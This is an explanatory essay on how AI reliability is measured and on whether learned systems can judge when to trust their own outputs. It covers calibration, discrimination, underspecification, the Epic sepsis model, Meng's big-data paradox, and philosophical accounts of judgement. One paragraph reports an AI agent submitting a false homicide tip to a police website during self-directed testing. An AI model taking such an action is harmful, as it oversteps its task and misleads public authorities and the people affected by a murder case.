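# Predictive Performance and Judgement in Autonomous AI: Whether a System Can Know When to Trust Its Own Outputs

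## Prediction, confidence and reliance: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data now read medical scans, predict the shapes of proteins, answer questions and write software. Their makers judge them mostly by predictive performance, meaning how often their outputs are right. Someone relying on a single output also needs a sign of whether that particular output is right. Human experts often give such a sign, as when a doctor says that a case is unusual or refers the patient to a colleague. People commonly call the capacity behind these signs "judgement", though philosophers dispute what judgement is and whether it differs from prediction. The debate about autonomous AI concerns whether a learned system can apply the same capacity to its own outputs.

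In this debate, "prediction" means any output of a learned system that can turn out right or wrong. Examples include forecasts, image labels, answers to questions and claims to have finished a task.

### Learning and testing

A learned system gets its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them by hand. Most current systems use deep learning, in which the program is a network of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and that this process repeats over enormous numbers of examples. If the network learns to recognise tumours, nobody has written down a rule for doing so. Whatever rule it uses is spread across the weights, and even the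 developers often cannot explain a system's behaviour or anticipate where it will fail.

A network could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some examples aside, train the system on the rest, and then test it on those they set aside. In MNIST, a long-used test of this kind, the system has to identify handwritten digits in small grey images. The best methods now get about 99.87% of them right. This figure is their accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are right over a stated set of cases.

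*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions that are jointly sufficient for a test score to carry over to new cases, such as the next digit. The test cases must be independent of the system, so developers must not have trained on them. They must also be drawn independently from a single source, or "distribution", and the new cases must come from that source too. Finally, there must be enough test cases, which is the easiest condition to meet. If a system's true accuracy is 90%, its measured score on 1,000 independent test cases will usually be within about two percentage points of that figure. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that weaker versions of the conditions are sometimes enough, but the error margins are then wider or more data is needed.

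The requirement of a common source matters most, and Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain why in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. A learned system picks up correlations and has no built-in way to tell causes from coincidences. If the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, every coincidence that helped in training will help again in the test. In one example they give from machine-learning competitions, the model of a medical machine was correlated with the disease. A network could score well there by detecting the machine, but only for as long as that correlation held.

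Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives a toy example of the same problem outside medicine. A model trained on points from a sine wave between −π and π follows the curve inside that interval but goes wrong outside it. If its developers had tested it on held-out points from the same interval, it would have scored excellently, and they would have had no sign of the failure from the score. The model also outputs a margin of error for each point, which widens outside the interval and so gives users a warning. Valdenegro-Toro adds that most models in practical use lack this capability.

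Sculley and colleagues consider the assumption of a common source "broken beyond repair" for chatbots and similar systems. People can type anything, each reply depends on the replies before it, and it is hard even to define what it would mean for two sets of possible conversations to have the same distribution. A test score for such a system is still informative, but how far it applies depends on its validity conditions, which are facts about the situation of use that are not part of the score.

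### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a system gives, in numbers or in words, that its own prediction is right. Many systems attach such a number to each prediction. Confidence can be good in two different ways, which a made-up example illustrates.

Systems A and B below give the same answers to the same ten questions and differ only in their confidence. Six of the answers are right, so both systems have an accuracy of 60%.

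| Question | Answer | Confidence of A | Confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 8 | right | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 10 | right | 0.60 | 0.94 |

(Ten cases are far too few to measure confidence in earnest. Think of each row as standing for a hundred like it.)

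A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it gives 80% confidence should be right. System A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this same case, a constant 60%, to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. System B discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. It gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, so anyone who kept only the answers above 90% would keep all six right ones and nothing else. However, its average confidence is 91% while its accuracy is 60%, and it gives 88% confidence to a wrong answer.

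The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as follows:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute expected calibration error, we sort the *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin *B*, we find the gap between the share of predictions that are right (acc) and the average confidence (conf). We then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. A perfect score is zero, which means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

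For A, all ten predictions fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.60 and confidence 0.60, so the error is 0. For B, with bins one tenth wide, four predictions fall between 0.8 and 0.9. Their average confidence is 0.85 and none is correct, a gap of 0.85. The other six have an average confidence of 0.95 and all are correct, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.37.

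That number depends on the choice of bins, which *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists among the measure's weaknesses. With bins two tenths wide, all ten of B's predictions in the table fall in the same bin, the right answers partly cancel the wrong ones, and the error drops to |0.60 − 0.91| = 0.31, even though the system hasn't changed.

The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win this bet, counting a tie as half a win. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. All 24 are ties for A, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, while B wins on every pair and has an AUROC of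 1.

Real systems fall in between. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and found that AUROC on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The errors of real networks can also resemble B's. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier designed in 1998 with a much deeper network from 2016. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the older one's roughly matched. This shows that accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse, although the result is dated and concerns image classifiers, so it is not evidence of how current language models behave.

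B is much better than A for someone who has to decide which answers to use, even though A does better on the Brier score, a common measure that responds to calibration and discrimination together. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A gets 0.24 and B gets 0.29. B is more useful because its fault can be repaired. Replacing every confidence above 0.90 with 1 and every one below with 0 makes B both calibrated and perfectly discriminating. No such relabelling can help A, because its confidence is constant and so contains no information about which answers are wrong. Finding the cut at 0.90 requires outside answers, which are correct answers obtained independently of the system. The repair methods that Guo and colleagues tested all need a held-out set of this kind and rely on the assumption that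 it comes from the same distribution as the cases to follow, as the accuracy test does.

### Three questions

People often confuse three questions about a learned system: whether it is usually correct, whether a particular output is correct, and whether the system can distinguish its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

Accuracy measures how often a system is right across a set of cases. This track record is evidence about whether a particular output is right, but it doesn't settle the question. Inferring from the record to a single case is still reasonable. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of the predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart writes that, given this record, it seems fair to say that we are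 justified in believing the next prediction, or at least in believing it to be an excellent approximation.

A system's overall accuracy seems a good guide to whether its next output will be right, but it becomes a weaker one when something is known that sets the next case apart. Suppose an image classifier is tested on 900 sharp images and 100 blurred ones, and gets 882 of the sharp ones and 68 of the blurred ones right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy on blurred images is only 68%, and a user who knows only the overall figure cannot find that out. Sometimes a system's weak spots are where people would not expect them. A brief by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that soon after its release in 2022, ChatGPT could find bugs in program code, yet in one dialogue it named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, then the sailfish, then the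 falcon again.

A system can tell whether it is right, in the sense used here, if something it produces (a confidence score, a widening margin of error, a request for help) takes different values when it is right and when it is wrong. This definition does not depend on any view about machine minds. Systems A and B show that whether a system can tell is independent of the other two questions. They are right equally often and on exactly the same cases, but only B's outputs contain the information about which cases those are. The CSET brief describes the attraction of systems that "know what they don't know". For example, a chatbot could show a confidence score beside each answer, and a self-driving vehicle could sound an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. The brief also warns that building such systems is harder than it first appears.

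### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. A person can trust something that is not trustworthy. Both are also relative to a task. For example, we trust a plumber to fix the pipes but may have no view about the plumber's medical advice.

Much of the philosophical literature is about what separates trust from mere reliance. One influential answer, from the philosopher Annette Baier, is that only trust can be betrayed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. On that view, it may be a mistake to speak of trusting a machine. The distinction matters little when deciding whether to use a prediction. In that context, trustworthiness can mean deserving reliance for a given use, and a system "trusts" its own output if it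 uses that output without checking it.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. Trust can be either one without the other. Suppose a hospital buys a classifier with a strong test record, but its scanners differ from the ones in the test in a way that makes the classifier unreliable. The hospital's trust is justified by the test record but is not well grounded. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) notes that people may also make the opposite error and leave a sound system unused because they distrust it. Trust should match trustworthiness, and a reliable sign attached to each output would help people achieve this case by case.

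### What autonomy adds

When a person reads each output before anything is done with it, that person can supply whatever the system lacks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, and it can use tools to run code, fill in forms and send messages. Its outputs become actions before anyone reviews them. Bengio and colleagues write that humans have fewer chances to intervene with such systems.

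In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, as Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The same words shown only to a tester would have been another false statement by a language model, but submitting them made them a tip in a homicide case. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News (2026) in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

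How often agents act without review depends on the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied the company's coding agent and found that new users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. In a separate sample of actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude itself made these classifications. So most agent actions in early 2026 still had some human involvement. But watching is a weaker safeguard than approving, because someone who steps in after an agent has sent an email can't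 undo it, as they could with an edit to a file.

If nobody reviews an output before it is used, only the system itself or a check built around it can hold the output back. The central question is therefore whether a learned system can represent the conditions under which its predictions hold, and do so well enough to recognise, before acting on a prediction, that it should not rely on it.

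## Why accuracy, speed and data volume do not establish trustworthiness

People who recommend an AI system often point out that it is accurate, that it is fast, and that its developers trained it on more data than anyone could read. The argument that this is not enough has five premises:

1. Accuracy is an average, and the next case may belong to a group on which the system does much worse.
2. Systems with equal test scores can behave differently in use.
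3. Adding data from a skewed source does not remove the skew.
4. Speed multiplies errors and outruns review.
5. A record with no failures is compatible with a failure rate that matters.

If these premises are true, someone can know that a system is accurate, fast and trained on vast data and still not know whether to rely on a particular output. The argument shows only that trustworthiness needs further evidence, not that accurate systems are untrustworthy. Some of the premises are stronger than others.

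### An average over unlike cases

A system's overall accuracy can be high even when its accuracy on one group of inputs is much lower, as it was with the blurred images. Suppose 95% of a system's inputs are easy and 5% are hard, and it gets 99.7% of the easy ones right and 86% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.997 + 0.05 × 0.86 = 0.990, or 99%. In 10,000 cases it makes about 28 errors on the 9,500 easy inputs and 70 on the 500 hard ones, an error rate of one in seven on the hard inputs. About 70% of its errors therefore come from 5% of the cases.

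Average accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. If half the inputs were hard, accuracy would drop to about 93%. That could easily happen to a medical system if doctors began sending it only the scans they found difficult.

Reporting accuracy separately for hard inputs runs into what philosophers call the reference-class problem, because every case belongs to many classes, each with its own accuracy. A scan may be hard, come from an elderly patient and have been taken on a particular machine. Narrower classes describe the case better but contain fewer test cases. With 500 hard scans in the test, the 86% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If only ten of them came from the machine in question, the margin for those ten would be more than 20 points. The class that fits the case perfectly contains only that case, so its accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which.

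The first premise is therefore true as a matter of arithmetic, but its importance varies. If a system is about equally accurate on every identifiable group, its average accuracy is a good guide to the next case.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually choose between systems by comparing test scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that these scores can miss differences between systems. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure can produce many different systems that do equally well on held-out data.

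Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two adjustable quantities, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early counts equally well. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

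D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was of little use in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated images. Even on the standard test, two copies typically gave different labels to 16% of the images, and a user could not decide which label to believe by comparing their nearly equal scores.

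The team also trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The new camera alone does not explain this variation, because it should have affected identically trained versions in the same way. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so a developer who had checked both accuracy and confidence on the familiar cameras would have had no warning of the difference.

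These models are now old, and the experiments do not directly show how current chatbots behave. But scale alone did not remove the effect. Copies of a larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger image collection, averaged 86.2% on the standard test with a spread of 0.1 points, but their spread on low-contrast images was still 1.9 points. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour a use requires. This works well for a change such as a new camera, but only if someone anticipates the change.

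### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet reported the model's performance as AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The figure was 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

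Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of sepsis taken from billing codes, which the author considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Both AUROC figures may therefore be correct, since Epic and the researchers tested the scores against different definitions of sepsis.

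Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can refit to data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

| Health system | AUROC, one result per stay | AUROC, each score, next 4 hours | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
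|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.86 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and roughly matched or beat Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, so a model sometimes performs as well in use as its developer reports. But all four systems had refitted the model before using it, and Wong and colleagues could not say how it would perform without refitting.

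The table also contains a reference-class problem, because a nurse deciding whether to act on one alert should use the second column of figures, which is lower everywhere. If each hospital set its alarm to catch 60% of cases, a score of 30 would trigger it in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

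### More data from a skewed source

The intuition that more data must lead to better results is a fallacy, according to *Six Statistical Senses* (Craiu, Gong and Meng, 2022). The clearest proof comes from an identity for averages that Meng (2018) derived in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

Suppose a population has *N* members and we want the average of some quantity *Y*, such as whether each person will vote for a given candidate (1 for yes, 0 for no). Our dataset contains *n* of them, a fraction *f* = *n*/*N*. Let *R* be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Writing E for an average over the whole population, the average in the dataset is E(*RY*)/E(*R*), and E(*R*) is simply *f*. The error of the dataset's average is therefore

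$$\frac{\mathrm{E}(RY)}{\mathrm{E}(R)}-\mathrm{E}(Y)=\frac{\mathrm{E}(RY)-\mathrm{E}(R)\,\mathrm{E}(Y)}{f}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Call the correlation between *R* and *Y* ρ, and the standard deviation of *Y* σ. Since *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and so

$$\text{error}=\frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

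The identity is exact regardless of how people came to be in the dataset, although it assumes that their answers are truthful. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves.

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. By Meng's rough guess, all the polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. A large online survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump. This looks negligible. In a tied race it would mean that 0.95% of Trump's voters responded and 1.05% of everyone else. But the identity gives an error of −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −0.025, which puts Trump's share 2.5 points too low. The typical error of a random sample of size *m* is σ/√*m*. Setting the two equal gives

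$$m=\frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}=\frac{0.01}{0.99\times 0.000025}\approx 400$$

The 2.3 million responses give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Someone who treated them as a random sample would calculate a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimate would be off by about 76 standard errors.

Suppose the polls doubled in size and both response rates doubled, to 1.9% and 2.1%. Trump's voters would still make up 47.5% of the sample and the error would still be 2.5 points, but the calculated margin of error would shrink. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies the framework to the 2024 election, shows that in a close race, if *f* and ρ stay the same, the number of standard errors by which a poll misses grows with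 the square root of its sample size.

The effect also appears in vaccination surveys. In India in 2021, a survey with about 25,000 respondents estimated vaccination less accurately than one with about 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). In the United States, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) described a Facebook survey whose margins of error were so small that they had essentially no chance of including the true figure. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objected that ρ leaves out survey errors other than biased sampling and doesn't help to judge whether a survey is good for tracking trends. This is a fair objection to using ρ to grade surveys, but it doesn't make sample size a reliable sign of accuracy.

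Test scores are averages too, so the identity applies to them. Let *Y* be 1 when a system's prediction is right. Suppose a system handles ten million cases with 90% accuracy, and 100,000 of them are used as a test. Correct answers are easier to obtain for simple cases, so suppose a case the system gets right has a 1.03% chance of entering the test and a case it gets wrong has a 0.7% chance. The measured accuracy will then be 93%. Here ρ is about 0.01, and the 100,000 test cases give an estimate about as accurate as 100 random ones would.

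Nobody can find ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has *R* = 1. Meng could estimate it for 2016 because the election results gave the actual vote shares. Reweighting the data helps only to the extent that someone knows how likely each kind of case was to be included.

The third premise has an exception when data cover nearly the whole population. The middle factor in the identity shrinks to zero as *f* approaches 1, so the average from such data can be only slightly skewed. Meng compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the better average unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Data volume is reassuring when it is large relative to everything the system will face, but few developers of general-purpose systems can say what their systems will face.

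### Errors at speed

Speed affects how many errors a system makes in a given time and what share of its outputs people can check, but not whether any single output is right. Suppose the 99% accurate system from earlier produces 1,000 outputs an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one. The system makes about 10 errors an hour, and the reviewer, checking 30 outputs an hour at random, finds an error about once every three hours. If the system becomes ten times faster with the same accuracy, it makes about 100 errors an hour, but the reviewer still checks only 30 outputs and finds errors no more often.

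The reviewer catches far more errors if the system can mark its hard inputs. At the original speed, there are 50 hard inputs an hour, and the system gets 7 of them wrong. If the reviewer spends all 30 checks on these inputs, they will find about 4 errors an hour.

The Epic models score every patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Staff could not review every score, so they see only the alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the volume substantially, but most alerts were still false. When the new version was right, however, its first alert typically came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. This early warning is the benefit of frequent scoring, and it may justify many false alarms. Speed is therefore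 a reason to plan for errors and review, but not a reason to distrust any particular output.

### Clean records and rare failures

Some failures are so serious that even one is too many, and the usual evidence that a system avoids them is a long run without any. Suppose an agent has completed *n* independent tasks with no serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.

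After 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 0.3%. For an agent that completes 1,000 tasks an hour, that would be three serious failures an hour. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tasks without a serious failure. At that speed, the agent would finish them in about four months, though an update to the model arguably restarts the count.

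The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. Someone with other evidence, such as a proof that the software cannot delete files, can reasonably believe that the rate is far below 3/*n*. The rule also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks were hard, the upper limit for hard tasks is 3/50, or 6%. If none were hard, the record sets no limit for hard tasks.

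### The reliabilist reply

Most people who use a thermometer couldn't explain how it works and have never tested it, but nobody thinks they're unreasonable to believe its readings. Reliabilism, a family of philosophical views, explains why. On the best-known version, Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't understand that process.

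Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this to computers in *Grounds for trust* (2019), under the name computational reliabilism. On their view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results when the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán (2025) applies the idea to machine learning, using the example of baricitinib, which an AI system identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The researchers could be justified in believing this output even if nobody could trace how the system reached it. If this argument works, it is an important reply to the many sceptics who point to the opacity of neural networks.

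Beisbart judges that we are justified in believing the next protein structure AlphaFold 2 predicts. Biologists compare such models' predictions with measured structures in a regular competition, and AlphaFold 2 did extraordinarily well there in 2020. Those comparisons are the reason to believe it, and without them the number of predictions would add nothing.

The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) disagrees, arguing that past reliability alone cannot justify relying on deep learning, whether the record is that of the whole field or of one model on new data. Computational reliabilists can accept much of this, because they ask for more than a record. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, lists "reliability indicators" that lie outside the algorithm, including validation methods and the use of existing scientific knowledge. *Epistemology gives a Future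 to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a more recent statement of the view, says that reliability gives someone "defeasible reasons" to use an output, meaning reasons that further information can overturn.

The reply does refute a strong reading of the first premise, that an average can never justify a belief about a single case. If a system is 99% accurate and you know nothing that sets the next case apart, 99% is the right level of confidence in its next output. Rejecting that output just because it might be wrong would mean rejecting what doctors and thermometers tell us too.

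The second and third premises still hold, because they concern whether the process is as reliable as its record suggests. Reliabilism makes justification depend on actual reliability, and results from a skewed test can differ from that by any amount. It is also hard to say which process to evaluate. In Michigan, it could be "the Epic sepsis model", which had respectable published figures, or "the Epic sepsis model on Michigan's patients", which had an AUROC of 0.63. Reliabilists call this the generality problem, and it is closely related to the reference-class problem.

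Some philosophers in the same broad tradition require more than high average accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes "safety" theories, on which a person knows something only if it would be true if they were to believe it. An average of 99% doesn't guarantee this for a hard input, where the same system is wrong one time in seven.

The fourth and fifth premises are mostly about action, which reliabilism doesn't settle. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that where deploying a model needs a moral justification, reliability is insufficient and robust human processes have to supply the rest. Even without moral questions, being justified in believing an output is different from being justified in acting on it. Suppose an action gains 1 unit when the 99% accurate system is right and loses 200 when it is wrong. Acting on every output then loses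 an average of about 1 unit per case, while acting only on the easy inputs gains about 0.4 units per action. Both policies use the same system with the same accuracy, but the second needs someone or something that can tell easy inputs from hard ones before acting.

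## What judgement is, and whether it differs from good prediction

People often use "judgement" to mean the ability to tell which predictions to act on. The best-known example of a prediction that needs judgement comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In a simple version, a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema this week, because he has gone almost every week for years. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would now think a visit very unlikely, but the formula has no input for broken legs and still gives 90%.

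The formula may still be perfectly calibrated over all the people and weeks it covers. Broken legs are so rare that a few hundred past cases might include none, and then no statistical method could estimate their effect. Adding an input for broken legs would help predict what this man will do, but not what a man whose house has just burned down will do. A person can see that a fire matters without ever having known one to keep somebody from the cinema. A formula therefore seems to need supervision by something other than a formula.

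Philosophers, economists and engineers disagree about what that something is, and the broken leg looks different on each of their accounts.

### Kant: applying a rule

Immanuel Kant argued in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that judgement is the capacity to tell whether a case falls under a rule, and that this capacity cannot consist of further rules. The argument is a regress:

1. To apply a rule to a case, someone must determine that the case falls under the rule.
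2. If they need a further rule to determine this, they must first determine that the case falls under the further rule.
3. The same holds for every rule after that, so someone who always needed another rule would never apply any.
4. People do apply rules, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another.

Kant thought that people could sharpen their judgement by practising on examples but could not learn it as a set of instructions. A doctor may know all the rules of pathology and still not see which of them applies to a particular patient.

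Suppose the formula's makers add a rule to ignore it whenever the man is unable to get to the cinema. Someone still has to decide whether he is unable. A broken leg usually counts, unlike a broken toe, but it might not if he has a friend with a car and the cinema has a ramp. Someone would also have to decide when a rule about cars and ramps applied. In a later book, *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), Kant described a "reflecting" kind of judgement, which starts from a particular case and looks for a concept that fits it. Noticing that a broken leg matters when none of the formula's rules mentions legs is closer to this kind of judgement.

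### Smith: answering to the world

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith contrasted judgement with "reckoning", in which a system manipulates representations without understanding what they represent. A system with judgement holds its representations answerable to the world. Smith requires that such a system "defers", which Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, explains as knowing that the world takes precedence when a representation disagrees with it. The system must also care whether it is right. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes Smith's statement that it must be able to distinguish right from wrong and "must care about the difference".

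Smith illustrates the contrast with a USB stick. A user clicks a button to copy a file to the stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps in another stick, and the computer copies the file onto that one. Having the computer check the stick's serial number might not prevent this, because the trickster could forge the number. Smith points out that the two sticks need not differ physically in any way the computer could detect at the moment of copying.

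The trickster could fool a person just as easily. The difference between the user and the computer is that the user meant one particular stick and, on hearing about the swap, would realise that the file had gone to the wrong one. The computer had only the description "what is in the drive", which the new stick fits as well as the old one did. Smith claims that the computer cannot distinguish the description from the object that happens to satisfy it, so it cannot register the swap as an error.

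The cinema formula is in the same position. Its inputs describe a man's age and habits, and that description still fits him exactly when he has a broken leg. Someone with judgement in Smith's sense is interested in the man himself and drops the description when it leaves out something important about him. Smith's concern with this problem goes back to his 1985 work on the gap between computer models and the world.

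Keer finds it hard to tell how much Smith's term covers. Distinguishing an object from a description of it is a fairly specific ability, but Smith also says that judgement involves "wisdom, prudence, even virtue". A system might have the specific ability without these other qualities.

### Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb: what outcomes are worth

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgement" in a narrower sense in *Prediction Machines* (2018). A prediction gives the chance of each outcome. Judgement is deciding what each outcome is worth, and someone needs both to make a decision.

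Suppose a friend is thinking of buying the man a non-refundable cinema ticket. The friend reckons that this is worth a net £6 if the man goes and loses £10 if he doesn't. If *p* is the chance that he goes, buying the ticket is worth on average

$$6p - 10(1-p) = 16p - 10$$

Buying the ticket has a positive expected value only if *p* is above 62.5%. At 90%, the expected gain is £4.40. If the broken leg reduces the chance to 2%, the expected loss is £9.68.

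The broken leg changed *p* but not the £6 or the £10. On the economists' account, then, Meehl's example shows a bad prediction caused by a missing input, rather than a lack of judgement. The friend would need judgement if he considered spending the evening with the injured man instead, and had to decide how much the man's company, or easing his loneliness, was worth.

### The operational account: answering, asking, deferring or stopping

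People who build or buy AI systems can define judgement purely by what a system does. On this operational account, a system has judgement to the extent that it chooses well between answering, asking for more information, deferring to someone else and stopping. Choosing well depends on the costs. If a wrong answer costs *L*, handing the case over costs *D*, and the system has confidence *c* in its answer, it should answer only when

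$$(1-c)\,L < D$$

With *L* = 10 and *D* = 2, the system should answer when its confidence is above 80%.

The cinema formula would fail this test because its 90% is above the threshold, so it would answer as usual. To pass, it would only need to lower its confidence when something happens that its makers did not allow for, and then refer the question to a person. It wouldn't need to predict whether a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema. This account is the least demanding of the four in one way, because it requires no understanding or concern.

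### How often people find a real broken leg

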